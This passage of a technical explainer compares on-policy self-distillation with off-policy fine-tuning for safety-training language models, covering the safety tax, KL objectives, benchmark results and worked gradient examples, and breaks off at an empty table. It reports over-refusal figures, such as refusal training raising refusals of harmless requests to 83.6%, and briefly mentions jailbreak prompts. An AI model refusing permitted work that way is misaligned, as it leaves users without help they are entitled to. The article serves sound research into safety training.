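# On-policy self-distillation for the safety alignment of language models, compared with off-policy fine-tuning

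## Safety fine-tuning, its cost in capability, and distillation

On-policy self-distillation trains a language model on answers it has just written. A second copy of the model, with extra instructions in its prompt, assigns its own probabilities to every word of each answer, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards those. Researchers first applied the method to mathematics. Since May 2026, several groups have applied it to safety, training models to refuse dangerous requests. They hope the models will lose less general ability than with the usual method, which trains them on a fixed set of safe answers.

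### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes the user's request and the answer so far (the prefix) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The model produces refusals in the same way as any other answer. A harmful continuation is likely after the prefix "Sure, here is" and much less likely after "I can't help".

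Models first learn these probabilities from very large collections of text. That teaches them to continue a document, and does little to stop them from answering a request for, say, a phishing email. Developers therefore train them further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training data are requests paired with answers to imitate. For a request q and an answer y, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

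where θ stands for the model's parameters, y_t for the token at position t, and y_{<t} for the prefix before it. The sum shrinks as the model gives each token of the written answer a higher probability. Every token counts equally, whether it decides anything or not.

Refusal training uses harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. Much of the recent work concerns reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, so dataset designers must also decide what the reasoning should look like. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two options. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they created, every answer has the same short thinking passage followed by a flat refusal. In SafeChain, an earlier dataset from another group, long reasoning precedes the refusal, and a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the text.

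Reinforcement learning needs no written answers. The model writes its own, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a reward. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request the model writes a group of answers, the grader gives answer i a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts the reward into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

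Training then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that eight answers to a harmful request include two refusals, and that a refusal earns 1 and anything else 0. Each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other answers about −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so training treats a harmless opening sentence the same as the harmful paragraph after it. If all eight answers comply with the request, their rewards are identical and they provide no training signal. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in mathematics training, where, within 100 steps, more than half of the GRPO batches had identical rewards.

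### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues ran their comparison on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the test requests and averaged 63.4% accuracy on three benchmarks of mathematics and science. Training on DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers to 0.8% and accuracy to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model from which other researchers had built s1.1-32B scored 40.8%, so refusal training removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the requests.

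Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Askell and colleagues had already discussed an "alignment tax", the general worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

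The 31-point loss is an early result from a harsh recipe. The training data held no harmless requests, which later work usually mixes in to protect ordinary helpfulness, and one of the three benchmarks, the AIME24 mathematics competition, has only thirty problems. DirectRefusal also lowered scores on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, by about 15 points each on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Later measurements show smaller losses, and some show gains. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied DirectRefusal to Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, using a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 45.0% to 40.6% on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter model it rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, with nearly all of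 the gain on GPQA. A claim that a method "reduces the safety tax" is therefore relative to a particular recipe and model.

In a 2025 result directly relevant to self-distillation, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lost only one point on GPQA when Huang and colleagues trained it on SafeChain. SafeChain's answers came from a closely related model, and they conjectured that safety data reduce capability less when they resemble what the model would have written anyway. The conjecture is plausible, but the same training lowered harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the GPQA loss may have been small partly because the training changed the model little.

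### What the tests count

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful attempts that draw a harmful answer. Most of this literature uses a classifier model to judge the answers, so the classifier's mistakes affect the rate. The rate also depends on how one counts repeated attempts. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average over all attempts and the share of harmful behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeded. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before any extra safety training, prompts that people had written to get round its refusals succeeded 31.5% of the time on average, but at least one prompt succeeded for each of the 159 behaviours.

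A model can reach a very low ASR by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues found that DirectRefusal cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 66% to 12% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.2% to 83.6%.

Three kinds of benchmark recur:

- Harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongReject, WildJailbreak) measure how often the model gives a harmful answer. Some are plain requests and others disguise their purpose.
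- Harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest, and the benign part of WildJailbreak) measure over-refusal. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process is the typical case.
- Mathematics and code (GSM8K, MATH500, HumanEval, MBPP), often with GPQA for science, measure the share of problems the model solves. They stand in for general capability, and leave out a good deal of it, such as writing or long conversations.

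### Distillation, and two choices within it

Reinforcement learning seems to improve safety with little loss of capability. When Lee and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the main source of reward, average reasoning accuracy went from 45.0% to 45.7%. The average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 37.0%. The run took 21.3 hours, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own safe answers took about three hours, including the time to generate them. Fine-tuning reduced the same average further, to 29.7%, but lowered reasoning accuracy by about one point. Distillation can also train on the model's current answers, as reinforcement learning does, with feedback at every token.

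In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher model. Its original purpose was to transfer the skill of a large model to a small one that costs less to run. The student can imitate text written by the teacher, which is a form of SFT, or it can match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which hold more information than the text. For example, where the text has only the word "cannot", the probabilities also show that "won't" was nearly as likely and "will" was not.

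Older forms of distillation use a fixed set of answers, so during training the student only continues prefixes from the dataset. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out that in use the student has to continue its own prefixes, which may look quite different. Since each token depends on the ones before it, an early mistake can lead to more. They instead have the student write the answers and the teacher supply probabilities for each position in them. An answer sampled from the student is called a rollout. Training is on-policy if it uses rollouts from the current student, and off-policy if it uses fixed answers.

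*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 blog post by the company Thinking Machines, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a beginner will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning is like playing many games without a coach and finding out only at the end of each game whether one has won. On-policy distillation is like playing one's own games while a teacher grades each move.

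Discussions of "self-generated" data often conflate the choice of whose answers the student trains on with the separate choice of teacher, which can be another model or a copy of the student. ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, is the most likely to cause this confusion. A frozen copy of the student's starting model receives each harmful request with an added instruction to refuse, a classifier discards the unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest. Although the teacher is a copy of the student, the training is off-policy because the answers stay the same while the student changes. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation.

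The reverse combination also exists. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the student writes the answers and a separate teacher model supplies the probabilities. The teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and the student is SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining. The remaining case in the table, OPSA, is Fu and colleagues' safety method.

| | Fixed answers (off-policy) | Fresh answers from the student (on-policy) |
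|---|---|---|
| **Teacher is another model** | SafeChain: a DeepSeek model writes the safe answers once | *Can Native Safety Travel?*: SafeLM supplies probabilities for SmolLM2's answers |
| **Teacher is a copy of the student** | ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues: the copy writes refusals once, under instruction | OPSA, by Fu and colleagues: the copy, under instruction, supplies probabilities for the student's answers |

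There is some evidence that the choice between on-policy and off-policy training and the choice of teacher each matter when the other is held fixed. In one pair of small models, with SafeLM as the teacher throughout, on-policy training gave SmolLM2 more robust safety than off-policy training did, and off-policy training could leave it less robust than conventional safety training. Lee and colleagues swapped fixed safety data between two models of similar size from different families. The Qwen3 model lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on the DeepSeek model's answers, so a teacher of similar size can still harm reasoning.

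ThinkSafe and OPSA also differ in the form of their training target, which the table does not show. ThinkSafe trains on text, raising the probability of the particular tokens that the copy wrote, while OPSA compares the full set of probabilities at each position. An experiment that compares OPSA with ThinkSafe therefore changes both the source of the answers and the form of the target, and a gain could come from either.

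### Where the method came from

The idea of using a prompted copy of a model as its own teacher goes back to Askell and colleagues, who called it context distillation. They had a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and wanted its effect without having to put it in front of every request. So they trained the model to minimise

$$D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

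a measure of the gap between the initial model p_0 with the prompt C and the trained model p_θ without it. The text X came from a large existing corpus, which makes the method off-policy. On toxicity the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Human raters still slightly preferred the prompted version, in about 53% of comparisons.

On-policy distillation developed separately, with a larger model as the teacher. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues tested it on T5 models and found that it improved students about twice as much as older forms of distillation on summarisation and arithmetic. MiniLLM, another 2023 method, also trained students on their own text. Interest grew after Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that a model reached 74.4% on AIME24 with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines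 reproduced the basic finding in October 2025 in an openly documented setup.

In January 2026 Zhao and colleagues combined the two lines and named the result on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student receives a mathematics problem and attempts it. The teacher, which is the same model, also receives a worked solution as privileged context, meaning text that only the teacher receives. At each position in the student's attempt, the teacher computes the probability of each possible next token without generating any text itself. The loss function penalises the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. On competition mathematics, OPSD matched GRPO with student answers limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GRPO.

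Fu and colleagues applied the method to safety in May 2026 as OPSA. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), from the same month, uses a similar teacher to spread safe behaviour across ten languages. Safety has no counterpart to the worked solution, so the privileged context is an instruction, for instance to refuse. An instruction is less reliable than a correct solution because it may have no effect on the teacher or may be wrong for the request. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), which extends the method to models that also take images, warns that misreading the user's intent could teach the student the wrong boundary. *EOPSA* (2026), from September, revises the method to train on only part of each answer.

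### Use by developers

No developer appears to have publicly reported using self-distillation with a safety instruction on a released model. The closest example is Xiaomi's, described in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The company first used reinforcement learning to train specialist teachers, including one for safety alignment, and then distilled them into a single student on the student's own rollouts. This is on-policy distillation, but the safety teacher received its own training, whereas the teacher in OPSA differs from the starting student only in its prompt.

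Other developers also use on-policy distillation to merge specialists. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several such systems, including DeepSeek-V4, which has more than ten teachers. Xiaomi kept the technique for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). An earlier release, MiMo-V2.5, came closer to self-distillation because its teachers could include a frozen snapshot of the student itself, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). But the snapshot was there to keep the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would have pushed it into unfamiliar territory.

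## One training step, beside off-policy fine-tuning

OPSA needs a list of requests labeled harmful or harmless, but no written answers. Fu and colleagues used the requests and labels from the SafeChain dataset, but not its answers. The student and the teacher start as copies of the same open model, and only the student's parameters change.

### From a request to an update

Each training step goes like this:

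1. The training software draws a batch of requests, some harmful and some harmless.
2. The student writes an answer to each one. Its prompt contains only the request, as it would in ordinary use.
3. The software gives the teacher the same request with an instruction in front of it, followed by the student's answer. The instruction is to refuse if the label is "harmful" and to help if the label is "harmless".
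4. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every position in the answer, without writing anything.
5. The loss function measures the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position and adds up the gaps.
6. The optimiser changes the student's parameters to shrink the total. The software discards the answers, and later steps use fresh ones from the updated student.

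An unsafe student asked for a phishing email might begin "Sure, here is a template". The teacher's prompt contains an order to refuse, so at the first position the teacher probably gives "Sure" a low probability and "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a high one. The gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities is large, and the update makes the student less likely to produce "Sure". At the second position, the prefix already contains "Sure" for both models, so the teacher can only assign probabilities to what might come next, after an opening that it would probably not have produced itself.

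Scoring an answer is much faster than writing one, because the student has to generate tokens one at a time, while the teacher can process all positions of the resulting text in a single pass. As Thinking Machines pointed out, the answer need not be complete because there is no final result to grade, so training can use short or truncated rollouts.

In the main OPSA runs, the teacher's prompt for a harmful request included the sentence "Your only allowed action is to refuse." It also included instructions to keep the refusal brief and not to offer safer or educational versions, academic discussion or partial answers with disclaimers. The prompt for a harmless request described it as safe and included instructions to answer completely, without refusing or adding disclaimers.

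Teacher and student start as identical models, so without the instruction to help they would give identical probabilities on harmless requests. Those requests would contribute nothing to the loss until training on harmful ones had begun to change the student. In their own version of the method, Lee and colleagues use an instruction only for harmful requests, so harmless requests only hold the student near its starting point. In OPSA, the instruction to help means that harmless requests can also push the student towards answering, from the first step.

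If someone mislabels a harmless request as harmful, the teacher is instructed to refuse it, and OPSA has no later check that would catch the mistake. The student never receives the label, in training or in use, so it has to learn to choose the kind of answer from the request alone.

### The objective

With harmful and harmless requests in a single sum, the OPSA objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c_q, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

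where

- θ stands for the student's parameters and θ̄ for the teacher's, which keep the student's starting values;
- Q is the set of training requests, q is one request, and c_q is the instruction that goes with its label;
- y is a rollout, |y| its length in tokens, and y_{<t} the prefix before position t;
- E means an average over the answers that the student might write to q, for which one sampled rollout stands in at each visit to the request;
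- p(· | …) is the full list of next-token probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary;
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, defined for two lists of probabilities P and R as the sum over all tokens v of P(v) log(P(v)/R(v)). It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise.

The divergence compares the teacher and student on the same request and prefix. At the start of training they also have the same parameters, so the loss comes entirely from the instruction c_q.

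The optimiser treats the rollout as fixed text. In the parent method, Zhao and colleagues compute gradients only through the student's probabilities and hold the teacher's constant. The optimiser therefore penalises each token only for the disagreement between student and teacher at that token's position. Suppose the student writes an innocent-looking sentence to which the teacher also assigns high probability, and the sentence leads into a harmful paragraph. The paragraph raises the loss, but the optimiser does not penalise the earlier sentence for it. Thinking Machines made the same simplification in its implementation. The company wrote that letting later penalties count against earlier tokens would be more correct mathematically but did not improve results in practice.

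The formulas differ slightly in how they handle length. Zhao and colleagues divide each answer's total by its number of tokens, so long and short answers count equally. The OPSA formula does not, so a long reasoning passage can contribute more to the loss than a one-line refusal.

### SafeChain and ThinkSafe

Training on SafeChain is ordinary SFT on another model's text. Its 40,000 requests come from WildJailbreak, which is also the source of one of the usual safety tests. Fu and colleagues say that a distilled DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters wrote the answers, while Lee and colleagues say it was the full DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion.

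Lee and colleagues also report that SafeChain includes a request only if a classifier judged all five sampled answers safe, and pairs it with one of those answers, picked at random. The student trains on these pairs for three passes. It learns to reproduce the larger model's wording and reasoning on every request, including harmless ones that it could already answer.

The five-answer rule favours requests that a model already handles well. If 90% of a model's answers to a request are safe, the rule keeps the request with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If half are safe, it keeps the request 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues applied the rule to answers that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote without any instruction to refuse. Training the model on what the rule kept left it no safer. The average of its three harmful-answer rates and its over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%.

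ThinkSafe avoids this with its instruction to refuse, two sentences stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should decline it. Lee and colleagues left the instruction out for harmless requests. They sampled one answer per request, including the reasoning before it, and filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta. Before fine-tuning, they removed the instruction from the examples so that the student would learn to give the same answers without it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell to 4.5%.

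The filter removed few answers from most models. It rejected 4.8% of the smallest Qwen3 model's answers to harmful requests and 0.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model's. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of smaller reasoning models, it rejected 12.9% of answers to harmful requests and 11.0% of answers to harmless ones. Because Llama Guard both filters the training answers and grades the safety tests, ThinkSafe might train a model to satisfy Llama Guard rather than to be safer. When Lee and colleagues used another classifier, WildGuard, as the filter instead, the safety average of each of the seven models changed by less than one point.

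The wording of the instruction made more difference than its position. On the smallest Qwen3 model, putting the instruction to refuse after the request worked about as well as putting it before. Asking the model to assess the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing gave less safe results than just telling it to refuse.

A needless refusal can easily pass this filter, because the classifier labels refusals as safe. OPSA has no filter, so if the teacher gives a high probability to a harmful continuation despite its instruction, the student trains towards it too.

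ThinkSafe's stored answers to harmful requests begin the way an instructed model would begin, usually with reasoning that leads to a refusal. OPSA instead trains the student on openings the student generates itself, including bad ones.

### One token, worked through

A small example with invented numbers shows how the losses differ. Suppose an answer to a harmful request can begin with only three tokens. The student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80, "I" 0.15 and "Sorry" 0.05. The teacher, instructed to refuse, gives them 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35.

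The KL in the OPSA formula is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability:

$$0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.80} + 0.60\ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.15} + 0.35\ln\tfrac{0.35}{0.05} = -0.14 + 0.83 + 0.68 = 1.37$$

The reverse KL swaps the two models and weights each token by the student's probability:

$$0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.05} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.60} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.35} = 2.22 - 0.21 - 0.10 = 1.91$$

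Both results are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The forward KL is large here because the student gives too little probability to two openings that are likely under the teacher. The reverse KL is large almost entirely because the student gives "Sure" much more probability than the teacher does.

The gradient on the logits shows what an update does. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. For the forward KL, the gradient on each token's logit is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. SFT follows the same rule, with a "teacher" that gives probability 1 to the token in the dataset and 0 to all others. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers a token's logit and a negative one raises it.

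| Token | Student | Teacher | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient | SFT gradient, target "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.05 | +0.75 | +0.69 | +0.80 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.85 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

All three losses lower the probability of "Sure" and raise that of "I". Both KL losses also raise the probability of "Sorry", because the teacher assigns it a high probability. SFT lowers it slightly, because the dataset happens to have "I" at this position and SFT treats every other token as wrong.

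Over many examples this error averages out. If 60% of the answers in a large dataset from the same teacher began with "I", 35% with "Sorry" and 5% with "Sure", the average SFT gradient would be (+0.75, −0.45, −0.30), exactly that of the forward KL. Thinking Machines made the general point that training on text sampled from a teacher has, on average, the same objective as matching the teacher's probabilities. SFT on the teacher's text is therefore a noisy form of forward KL, computed on the teacher's prefixes instead of the student's. ThinkSafe samples one answer per request and trains the student on it three times, so the noise can average out only across different requests.

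At some positions, teacher and student agree. In the middle of a sentence, for example, both might give three possible next words probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The gradient of the KL divergence, forward or reverse, is then zero, and the update leaves these probabilities alone. SFT still produces a gradient, which is (−0.30, +0.20, +0.10) if the dataset has the most likely word and (+0.70, −0.80, +0.10) if it has the second. These gradients cancel over many samples, but any actual batch leaves a remainder that moves the student away from where it was.

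Thinking Machines suggested this as a possible reason why the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got worse at following instructions when the company fine-tuned it on the model's own answers. This happened at every practical learning rate. The difference between a zero gradient and one that is zero only on average is also one reason to hope that OPSA reduces capability less than off-policy fine-tuning does.

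### Forward, reverse or a mixture

Both forms of KL reach zero only when student and teacher match exactly. If the student could match the teacher everywhere and trained long enough, the choice of KL would not matter. In practice, the student lacks the instruction, uses the same parameters for all requests and trains for a limited time, so the choice affects what it learns.

The routes differ most when the student gives one token nearly all the probability. If the student's probabilities in the example change to 0.998 for "Sure" and 0.001 for each of the others, the forward-KL gradient on "Sure" rises to +0.95. The reverse-KL gradient falls to about +0.02, because each of its terms is weighted by the student's own probability, which is almost zero for the alternatives. In practice, according to Thinking Machines, forward KL can teach a student to use tokens it never used before, while reverse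 KL selects among behaviors it already has. By this reasoning, a model that complies with a harmful request almost every time would be slow to change under reverse KL alone.

Although their formula has forward KL, Fu and colleagues used an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL in their main runs, following the practice of NVIDIA's NeMo RL training library. They compared the three options on the smallest Qwen3 model, with the same data and settings:

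| Loss | Average harmful-answer rate | Average over-refusal rate | Composite safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.83% | 10.25% | 88.80 |
| Reverse KL | 13.55% | 8.49% | 88.48 |
| Equal mixture | 15.42% | 6.41% | 88.18 |

The composite score is 100 minus the mean of three harmful-answer rates and two over-refusal rates, so harmful answers get three fifths of the weight. Forward KL scores highest by a narrow margin. Fu and colleagues prefer the mixture because needless refusals are the failure that users notice most. If harm and over-refusal have equal weight, the three options have nearly equal means of 11.0%, 11.0% and 10.9%.

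All three versions brought harmful answers down from 65.9%, so the choice of KL direction mattered much less than the training itself. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL unexpectedly produced more harmful answers and fewer refusals than either loss alone. Fu and colleagues explain that forward KL suppresses harmful continuations more aggressively while reverse KL better preserves helpful ones, but this does not predict that a mixture would fall outside the range of the two. Each figure comes from one training run with one random seed, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks reported in the table, so some of the differences may be chance. Results from one small model are also weak evidence for a general rule about KL direction.

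Zhao and colleagues also allow the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the student and the teacher each with a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, it never exceeds 0.69 nats, whereas either KL divergence can grow without limit when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other favours.

### Scoring only the token that the student wrote

The losses so far use the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A cheaper version uses one number per position, the probability of the token that the student actually wrote. The software takes the difference between two logarithms,

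$$A_t = \log p_{\bar\theta}(y_t \mid c_q, q, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

and treats it as a reward for that token. The reward is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and negative if the teacher finds it less likely. It takes the place of the advantage in GRPO, but differs from token to token.

Thinking Machines used this version throughout its experiments. The company built it with a small change to existing reinforcement-learning code, which already computes the student's log-probabilities and only needs the teacher's added. Zhao and colleagues present it as an alternative to their main, full-vocabulary objective.

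In the worked example, writing "Sure" gets a reward of −2.77, "I" gets +1.39 and "Sorry" gets +1.95. The average reward, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −1.91, which is the negative of the reverse KL. The average gradient also equals the reverse-KL gradient, so the two versions give the same update on average.

A single rollout can be much less informative than the full-vocabulary loss. The student samples "Sure" 80% of the time, and the penalty for it gives a gradient of (+0.55, −0.42, −0.14). This raises "I" three times as much as "Sorry", in proportion to the student's existing probabilities, although the teacher gives "Sorry" more than half the probability of "I". The student learns that "Sure" was a bad choice, but it gets information about the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives only in rollouts where it samples one of them. The full-vocabulary loss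 provides both kinds of information every time the student reaches this position.

Where the models agree, both versions give zero. The two log-probabilities are then equal for every token the student might write, so the reward is zero each time, without the noise that SFT produces.

### Settings, hardware and time

Fu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters) and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (1.5 and 8 billion). They updated all of each model's parameters with the AdamW optimiser, making three passes over SafeChain's 40,000 requests. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00001 over the first tenth of training, then fell along a cosine curve.

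In each step, the optimiser drew 128 requests and made two updates with 64 rollouts each. The second update used answers the student had generated before the first, so the training was very slightly off-policy. Each run had about 1,875 updates. On the smallest Qwen3 model, all versions in the KL comparison had their best safety score after the first pass, or about 625 updates.

Fu and colleagues used modest hardware by the standards of the field. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on two NVIDIA A100 GPUs and the 8-billion-parameter models on four. They do not report how long the runs took.

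Lee and colleagues give times for their comparison of ThinkSafe with GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, which also included on-policy self-distillation. All the runs used two of NVIDIA's newer H100 processors. The GRPO baseline generated eight answers to each request. The reward for each was Llama Guard's probability that the answer was safe, plus a point if it had exactly one properly marked reasoning passage. The self-distillation baseline scored one rollout per request, up to 4,096 tokens, with full-vocabulary reverse KL. They also tested a variant of ThinkSafe that keeps the stored answers but, for the harmless ones, replaces SFT on the text with forward KL between the frozen copy's probabilities and the student's.

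| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL on harmless answers | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

The hours for both forms of ThinkSafe include generating the data. Self-distillation achieved better safety than GRPO with the same reasoning accuracy, but it was the slowest method, even though GRPO generated eight answers per request. Lee and colleagues attribute the slowness to repeated generation and teacher scoring. They also wrote their own trainer for self-distillation but used an established library for GRPO, so some of the gap may come from the software.

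The KL variant of ThinkSafe is the most informative of the four. Although it is still off-policy, it closed most of the reasoning gap to the on-policy methods and had the best safety average, in less than a tenth of the time that self-distillation took. On this model, part of the apparent benefit of fresh rollouts therefore seems to come from matching full probabilities instead of sampled text. The evidence comes from one small model, and the reasoning scores are less than two points apart. The self-distillation baseline was also not quite OPSA. It used only reverse KL, trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, and gave the teacher ThinkSafe's two-sentence instruction instead of the stricter one that Fu and colleagues selected.

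## Why training on the model's own outputs may cost less capability

In Lee and colleagues' comparison, matching probabilities on stored harmless answers recovered most of the lost reasoning accuracy without fresh rollouts, so it is unclear what fresh rollouts add. Researchers have offered three reasons why on-policy self-distillation might protect capability: the teacher corrects the student on prefixes the student will reach, the student stays closer to its starting distribution, and the updates occur mainly where teacher and student disagree. Most of the evidence comes from training on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and only a little from safety training.

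### Prefixes that the student will reach

Agarwal and colleagues warned that a student trained on fixed answers must, when used, continue prefixes it wrote itself, which are unfamiliar to it, so one mistake can lead to more. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this problem exposure bias, crediting the term to Bengio and colleagues (2015). On-policy rollouts contain those prefixes, so training on them should help, as long as the teacher's probabilities show how to continue.

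Exposure bias should matter more in longer answers. If a student had a 0.1% chance per token of departing from the kind of text it was trained on, it would do so in about 5% of 50-token refusals and about 98% of 4,000-token reasoning passages.

A direct test has to keep the teacher the same and change only whose prefixes the student trains on. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, ran one on a tool-use task, where the model reads a description of software functions and must produce the right call. Their method is on-policy self-distillation with a worked example in the teacher's prompt. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of the problems without the example and 100% with it. They trained students from this teacher in three ways: on-policy, by SFT on answers sampled from the teacher, and by KL matching on a fixed set of the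 teacher's answers. Both offline versions did better than SFT on the original demonstrations, but neither did as well as on-policy training. The KL version matches full probabilities, as on-policy training does, so its weaker result suggests that the prefixes explain the difference. This is good evidence for the argument, though it comes from a single task.

The teacher is less reliable in long answers, because it also has to continue from text that it would not have written. Li and colleagues took mathematics answers of more than 16,000 tokens from a student, cut them off at several points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points above after 16,000. In training, rollouts of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens produced the best students, while runs with 10,000 or 15,000 tokens levelled off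 or got worse. In the longest runs, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of answers and then progressively earlier.

Exposure bias can explain why a student would learn to refuse more reliably, since it practises on its own bad openings, but not why it would stay good at mathematics, which the safety data don't teach.

### A smaller shift from the starting model

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. The safety tax is a case of this in which the model is learning to refuse. One explanation is that a model forgets more the further training moves its probabilities from where they started, and that on-policy training reaches the same performance while moving them less.

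Both claims come from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. A low learning rate can make any method appear to preserve existing abilities, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old tasks. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, whereas SFT improved the new task but worsened the old ones, most sharply in mathematics.

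They then looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on requests from the new task. To test it under controlled conditions, they trained a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothing. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for the size of the change in the network's weights, depending on how they measured that change. For the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

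Two differences from SFT could explain GRPO's smaller shift. GRPO trains on the model's own answers, and it penalises the wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested two more methods on the science task. One trained on the model's own fresh answers but used only the correct ones, which amounts to SFT on current rollouts. The other trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources. The first behaved like GRPO, with a small shift and little forgetting, and the second behaved like SFT. So penalising wrong answers did not explain the smaller shift. But the outside answers were fixed and also did not come from the model, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

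*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model on a fixed set of its own answers. In this method, called "Self-SFT", the starting model writes five answers to each question, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them for two passes. Self-SFT uses the same idea as ThinkSafe, with a correctness check in place of the safety classifier. The table compares Self-SFT with SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers and with GRPO. Each cell gives the average accuracy loss on other tasks, in points, followed by the KL divergence from the starting model.

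| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT on another model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
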